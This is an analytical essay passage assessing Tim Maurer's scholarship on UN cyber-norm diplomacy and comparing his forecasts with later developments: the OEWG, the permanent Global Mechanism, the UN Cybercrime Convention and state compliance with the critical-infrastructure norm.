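Maurer and Taylor saw three ways forward, which governments could combine. One was to continue at the UN, through another expert group, an open-ended working group, a new committee like the one on outer space, or a transfer of the legal questions to the General Assembly's Sixth Committee. Another was Microsoft's proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which states would agree not to attack companies and critical infrastructure, and an independent body would publicly identify attackers. Maurer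 and Taylor doubted that states could agree on anything so ambitious when they still disagreed about what cyber-security means.

The third was a series of narrow deals on shared interests. Maurer and Taylor cited a proposal by the Carnegie Endowment, where both worked, for a G20 agreement on protecting financial stability. Maurer's 2011 paper had opened with a similar case, the American reluctance to hack into banks.

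Their model for such deals was the US-China agreement of 2015, which they called "the most effective commitment to date". They cited multiple reports that it had contributed to a fall in malicious activity between the two countries. The best-known evidence is weaker than they implied. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by China-based groups into organisations in the United States and 25 other countries had declined since mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the agreement. Maurer had been more careful in December 2016, when he wrote only that the agreement "may have contributed".

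An episode in Maurer's thesis also raises doubts about how well the two governments understood each other. In 2015 Washington asked Beijing to arrest hackers it blamed for economic espionage. Beijing instead pointed to the arrest of people allegedly behind the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials then had to explain that they resented that theft but regarded it as political espionage, which international law does not prohibit.

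Later evidence was less favourable to the agreement. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and its deputy attorney general said the alleged conduct broke the 2015 commitment. Healey and Maurer had already argued that "less but not zero" would still be a win. That seems a reasonable standard, but meeting it requires evidence that the agreement caused the reduction, and the dates don't show whether it did.

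At the UN, governments soon took two of the routes that Maurer and Taylor had listed. In the autumn of 2018 the United States proposed a sixth GGE, again with 25 members, to sit from 2019 to 2021. Russia proposed an open-ended working group (OEWG), which any member state could join, and promised a "more democratic, inclusive, and transparent" process. The General Assembly approved both in December. In 2016 Maurer had asked whether the GGE would become an open-ended group, but he had seen little interest in a sixth GGE in the same form.

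Western governments were wary of the OEWG at first because, as Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls, they feared it would lead to a binding treaty. Many other states liked the prospect of taking part. The American resolution kept the dispute over international law, which had caused the fifth group to fail, out of the new GGE's main report by having members set out their national views in an annex.

### "A Dose of Realism"

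In *A Dose of Realism* (2020), Maurer asks what the UN process had contributed, why it collapsed in 2017, and why member states then created two processes for the same issue, which he calls unprecedented at the UN. The article appeared online in 2019 and is part of his doctoral thesis.

His assessment of the norms is bleak. They "remain highly contested" between governments and fragmented within individual governments. The norms that states have explicitly agreed on are voluntary, vaguely defined and weakly internalised. States are also slowly developing implicit norms through their actions, but secrecy makes these hard to study. Agreement on how states may use coercive cyber power is "still nascent".

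Maurer still credits the UN talks with bringing the main disagreements into focus, confirming that existing international law applies, and serving as an "incubator" in which states developed new norms that then spread elsewhere. He attributes both the collapse and the creation of two groups to rising tensions (above all between the United States and Russia), competing tactics, and pressure to let more countries take part.

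To explain this, Maurer supplements Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle with later research on how states contest norms. Some of these scholars separate disputes over whether a norm is valid from disputes over how to apply it, and Antje Wiener adds disputes over who gets to take part. These distinctions fit the events well. Before 2013, governments argued mainly about whether existing law was valid in cyberspace. In 2017 many of their arguments were about how to apply it, though Cuba's rejection of humanitarian law looks more like a return to the dispute over validity. The creation of the OEWG was largely about who could take part.

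The thesis also traces the quarrel to a deeper disagreement over what "information security" covers. It began as a technical term for protecting data, but Russia, and later China, came to include content that they consider a threat. Maurer quotes a Russian foreign ministry official, Ilya Rogachev, who said in 2015 that for his government "information security is also about content". Britain told the UN that it did not accept this meaning, because governments could use it to justify limits on free expression. Maurer therefore sees the dispute over norms as partly one between open and closed political systems, and he thinks a government that puts its own survival first may tolerate a good deal of economic damage before it compromises.

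A recurring puzzle in the article is that the talks collapsed in the same year as WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware that each caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. In 2011 Maurer had suggested that widely reported incidents help bring governments into negotiations. The events of 2017 are evidence against a simple version of that idea. But they are weaker evidence than they first appear, because WannaCry struck in May, when the experts had one session left, and NotPetya struck on 27 June, after the talks had failed.

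### The 2020 workshop

In October 2019 Maurer's programme at Carnegie and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House brought together about three dozen officials, executives and academics to discuss the competing efforts to create cyber norms. In their paper on the workshop, Ruhl, Maurer and their colleagues mix the participants' opinions with their own. The paper discloses that Microsoft paid for part of the workshop and that Duncan Hollis, a co-author, was a regular consultant to the company.

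The participants were fairly relaxed about having so many processes, which they saw as a way to involve more people and to stop a blockage in one forum from halting everything. They were optimistic about the OEWG after its first meetings, and several thought that more lists of norms would be of little use. Some thought norms were developing slowly, while others thought, as Maurer had in 2011, that they were emerging rather quickly by historical standards. Another group believed that no great power would change its behaviour without a catastrophe, which one participant called a "cyber Hiroshima".

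In their own assessment of the GGE, the authors questioned how far even its members had internalised the norms. They cited Russia's reported attack on the Ukrainian power grid after the 2015 report. But they added that Russia denied involvement, and that the relevant norm applies only in peacetime, so it may not have applied if Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. They warned that the GGE and the OEWG might compete, and thought that some consolidation would eventually be needed, partly because poorer countries cannot afford to send diplomats to so many meetings. They recommended comparing specific norms with what states actually do, and finding incentives for states to comply. *Cyber Norms Processes at a Crossroads*, a shorter companion article that Hoffman, Hollis and Ruhl (2020) wrote without Maurer, also treated incentives and the nature of cyberspace as bigger obstacles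 than fragmentation.

The Paris Call, one of their cases, shows why counting supporters was no longer enough. France launched this set of nine voluntary principles in 2018, and by January 2020 76 countries supported it. They made up 39 per cent of UN members, more than the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point for norms. But the United States, Russia, China and India had not signed, and Ruhl and colleagues expected the Call's impact to remain limited unless more great powers joined.

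### What Maurer revised and what he kept

Maurer's view changed most clearly on contestation. In 2016 he and Healey thought that it had largely ended in 2013, but three years later he made it the subject of an article. He also became more cautious about the norms' progress. In 2011 he had seen signs of movement towards a cascade, but after two successful reports and one failure he described agreement as nascent. In 2016 he had praised the diplomats while raising doubts about implementation, and those doubts later became his main finding.

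Maurer did not give up on the UN. The "incubator" he described in 2019 is close to the organisational platform he described in 2011, and he still explained the swings in the talks largely by relations between the main governments. He also still judged progress over decades, so he could call the record remarkable in 2018, nine months after the fifth group had failed. The drawback of this view is that if norms take decades to form, neither one failed group nor one successful report can show whether the effort is working.

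## How do Maurer's expectations compare with events up to 2026?

Maurer and his co-authors warned in 2020 that the sixth GGE and the OEWG might compete, but both groups agreed on reports in 2021. By then the General Assembly had decided to set up another OEWG, to run until 2025. Burhan Gafoor, a Singaporean diplomat, chaired its eleven sessions. States adopted its annual reports by consensus in 2022, 2023 and 2024. They also adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus on 11 July 2025.

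### A permanent forum

The main result of those years was an agreement to replace the temporary groups with a standing forum, usually called the Global Mechanism. Gafoor listed this agreement first among five areas of progress when he addressed the First Committee in October 2025, according to the United Nations transcript. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the effort to create a permanent process "arguably as significant" as the group's work on the rules in *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026).

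The Global Mechanism is open to every member state, decides by consensus, reports to the First Committee and has no end date. It holds a plenary each year and has two smaller thematic groups, one on specific threats and the other on helping states build capacity. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building.

The Global Mechanism's first year began with procedural disputes. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda in March 2026, and that the meeting ended without agreement on it. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, settled the matter in informal talks, and states adopted the agenda without objection when the first full plenary opened on 20 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*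 summarises that week. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who complained that López had picked the leaders of the thematic groups herself. Delegations also argued over a rule that lets any state object to the accreditation of companies and civil society groups. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has scheduled the thematic groups' meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

The big powers support the forum for different reasons. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* in the First Committee in autumn 2025, American diplomats joined the consensus but warned against "exorbitant costs" and objected to any mention of gender or the UN's development goals. They did not object to the eleven norms of 2015. In the same statement, they explained their vote against a resolution on military AI by rejecting any UN attempt to "assert control over AI", so their support for the forum did not come from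 general goodwill towards the UN.

Russia still wants a treaty, as it did in 1998. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), the Russian delegation called for a universal convention on information security and said the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law was unacceptable. Russia pressed for binding agreements again at the July 2026 plenary, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). China made no separate statement in the compendium but joined Russia and nine other countries in complaining that the 2025 report did too little towards new norms and legally binding obligations.

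### What states added after 2015

In RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026), James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the eleven norms of 2015 the "high-water mark" of the UN talks. He writes that states proposed two more in the OEWG, on access to information technology and on countermeasures, but adopted neither. His count matches the OEWG's final report of 2025, in which states reaffirmed the eleven norms and recorded that "several proposals" for new ones were still under discussion.

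The split over new norms was fairly predictable. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that Western governments wanted to carry out the existing norms and leave new ones to the future forum, while another group of countries wanted to keep developing new ones. They compromised by softening the language on additional norms. A voluntary checklist of practical steps for implementing the existing norms had broad support, but states passed it to the Global Mechanism for more discussion instead of adopting it. Lewis thinks the checklist requires very little, such as acknowledging receipt of a message.

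But counting norms misses a change in how the texts treat law. In 2015 the experts could not agree to name international humanitarian law, and in 2017 the dispute over it contributed to the fifth GGE's failure. The sixth GGE did name it in 2021. Its members noted that this law applies only in armed conflict, called for more study of how and when its principles apply, and added that recalling them "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". This addition addresses the objection Cuba had raised in 2017. The passage, which Lewis does not mention, is a reason to think he dates the high-water mark slightly too early, at least for the legal side of the talks.

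The advance was fragile, though. The 2025 report quotes the 2021 passage without building on it, and Cuba and Nicaragua again rejected attempts to apply humanitarian law to cyberspace. Their bloc is not fully united. Niger signed the same joint statement as Cuba and Nicaragua, but in its own statement in the United Nations compendium, it welcomes the report's treatment of international law and asks for closer analysis of how distinction and proportionality apply to cyber operations. Lewis also finds China's position more nuanced than it used to be.

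Other governments regretted what the negotiators had cut. Australia complained that they had deleted a reference to a resolution the 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent conference had adopted on the subject. Egypt found it "very alarming" that the Global Mechanism would have no thematic group on international law. El Salvador objected to the removal of a list of critical sectors (health, shipping, aviation, finance, energy and water) that states had agreed on only a year earlier.

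### The treaty on cyber-crime

States reached a binding agreement in Maurer's economic stream, where they were still deadlocked in 2010. Russia, which had not joined the Budapest Convention, proposed a UN treaty, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations despite American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. More than sixty states, including Russia and China, signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The European Union also signed, but the United States did not that day. The treaty needs forty ratifications to take effect.

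Western states failed to prevent a UN treaty but influenced its contents, and much of the convention's text on investigations follows the Budapest Convention. Human-rights groups object mainly to how broadly it applies. Governments must help each other collect electronic evidence on any crime that carries at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticism of the government or same-sex relations. Defenders of the treaty reply that it can't be interpreted to permit the suppression of human rights, and that a state may refuse a request if it suspects political persecution. But the right of refusal protects people only when the government receiving the request wants to use it, so it would do little for a dissident whose data is held in a country friendly to the one asking.

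Russia treats the convention as proof that existing law is not enough for cyberspace in general. That argument seems weak, because a treaty on how police forces cooperate against criminals has little bearing on whether the UN Charter adequately covers attacks by one state on another.

### Maurer's forecasts

Maurer's clearest prediction, that the fifth GGE would agree on a report in 2017, was wrong. The next GGE report came in 2021, six years after the previous one.

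His claim with Taylor in 2018 that the failure was only a "temporary pit stop" has held up much better, at least as a description of the diplomacy, which they were mostly writing about. The talks resumed within two years, grew to include every member state and became permanent. But states have not agreed on any new norms in eleven years, and Lewis sees "no space" for agreement on any in the current political climate.

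Maurer had good instincts in 2016 about the form the talks would take. He asked whether the GGE would give way to an open-ended group, and it did. He had seen little interest in a sixth GGE, which went on to succeed, but by 2025 nobody had revived the format. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six GGEs and two OEWGs before the permanent forum.

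The 2011 paper's explanation for the uneven progress is harder to judge. Maurer thought that progress followed relations between the main powers and changes of government. The 2021 reports fit this well, since both came within months of Joe Biden replacing Donald Trump, but the next four years do not. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, relations between Moscow and Washington became far worse than in 2017, when the fifth GGE failed, yet the OEWG still adopted all its reports by consensus. It adopted the last of them after Trump had returned to office. His return changed what American diplomats complained about but did not lead them to block the report.

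The explanation could still hold if bad relations now limit what the reports contain but no longer decide whether there is a report. The record since 2022 is consistent with this, because the contested matters (new norms, humanitarian law, a treaty) all went to the next forum undecided. The statements of July 2025 suggest why nobody blocked the result. Egypt, for example, disliked several parts of the text but accepted it because it did not want to leave "a vacuum or competitive initiatives". After seeing two groups run in parallel, many governments probably thought that losing the single forum would be worse than a thin report, a motive that Maurer's 2011 model did not include.

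The case for narrow deals, which Maurer and Taylor made in 2018, has a mixed record. Their best example was the US-China agreement on commercial espionage, which they called the "most effective commitment to date". According to Lewis, it "collapsed after a few months", when Chinese hackers went back to stealing trade secrets and Washington did not object. He thinks the two governments had never agreed on what they were banning. Both accepted spying on companies for national security, but the Chinese side argued that building up the country's technology base was itself a matter of national security. Lewis gives no figures, and his dates are hard to reconcile with reports that the hacking declined in 2016. Even so, his account and Maurer and Taylor's assessment can't both be right, and a misunderstanding over what the deal banned would explain why it did not last.

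A better example came from inside the UN in May 2024, when states launched a global directory of contact points, which Russia had proposed. It lists the diplomats and technical staff a government can contact in another country during an incident. In March 2025 Gafoor ran four days of simulation exercises so that countries could practise using it. The big rivals all support this narrow agreement, which took shape while they were deadlocked on almost everything else. Its value in a crisis is less certain. Lewis considers the UN's confidence-building measures "largely symbolic", because most of the countries exchanging information are unlikely to attack each other, and because advance notice, a staple of Cold War arms control, makes no sense for operations that rely on surprise.

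The cyber-crime treaty could also count as a narrow deal, since states concluded it without settling what "information security" means. But it did not resolve their wider disagreement, and Russia used it as another argument for a broader convention.

In 2011 Maurer saw movement towards a norm cascade. Judged by endorsement, he was right. Thirty-six countries sponsored the 2010 resolution, and in 2025 all 193 UN members accepted a report that reaffirms eleven specific norms, far exceeding the one-third threshold. But a consensus report doesn't show which governments want the norms and which merely had no reason to object. A cascade also requires states to press each other to comply. The UN's norms are supposed to make that possible, and the final report of 2025 describes them as allowing the international community "to assess the activities of States". However, the report contains no finding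 that any named country has broken a norm.

### Do states leave critical infrastructure alone?

The most important test is the norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. To show that a state has broken it, an accuser has to establish that the target was critical infrastructure, that the state was behind the attack, and that the attack violated international law.

Each of these leaves room for dispute. Eviatar Matania's worry about what counts as critical still stands, because the 2025 report confirms that each state may decide for itself. The sector list that El Salvador wanted to keep would at least have given an accuser some agreed basis for calling a target critical. Who carried out an attack can also be disputed. UNIDIR reports that several delegations at the July 2026 plenary described governments, criminal gangs and activist hackers becoming harder to tell apart,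 and governments using proxies so that they can deny involvement. Ireland and Tonga brought up ransomware attacks they had suffered, in 2021 and 2023 respectively. Such attacks can do great harm to public services, but they breach this norm only if a government ordered or backed them. They may raise a question under a different norm, about states that knowingly let their territory be used for them.

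The wording also doesn't cover a practice that worries Lewis. A government can hide dormant malware in a foreign power grid and switch it on in a war. Until then, the government has arguably not damaged or impaired anything. Lewis proposes a new norm against doing this in peacetime. He concedes that "peacetime" is open to argument and that no country will give up surprise attack.

The UN evidence on how often states break the norm is vague. In the 2025 report every member state, including those usually accused, expressed "serious concern" at the increase in malicious activity affecting critical infrastructure. The report gives no figure for the increase and does not separate attacks by governments from those by criminals. Better detection would also increase the number of known incidents, and an attack that a government considered but decided against leaves no trace. Lewis says that states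 often break the norms and that violations of sovereignty in cyberspace are "routine". He was a rapporteur for the GGEs of 2010, 2013 and 2015, so he has no obvious motive to belittle their work. But his claim is an experienced observer's judgement, not a count, and he gives no rate of compliance for this norm.

How states react to cyberattacks may be better evidence about the norm than the number of attacks, because a norm can survive violations if other states condemn them. Lewis points out that before 1990, troops crossing the border between East and West would have brought a prompt and forceful response, whereas only a handful of cyber incidents have done so. He writes that governments "have become inured" to the rest. If he is right, that is stronger evidence against the norm than the attacks themselves.

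Lewis doubts that an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, could work for cyberspace or that states would accept it. He prefers something like the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement in which governments share intelligence on missile exports and rarely break the rules. But its members already agreed that the spread of missiles was dangerous, while Lewis himself says that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. He would also like the Security Council to take up more cases, but Russia, China and the United States could each veto any finding against themselves.
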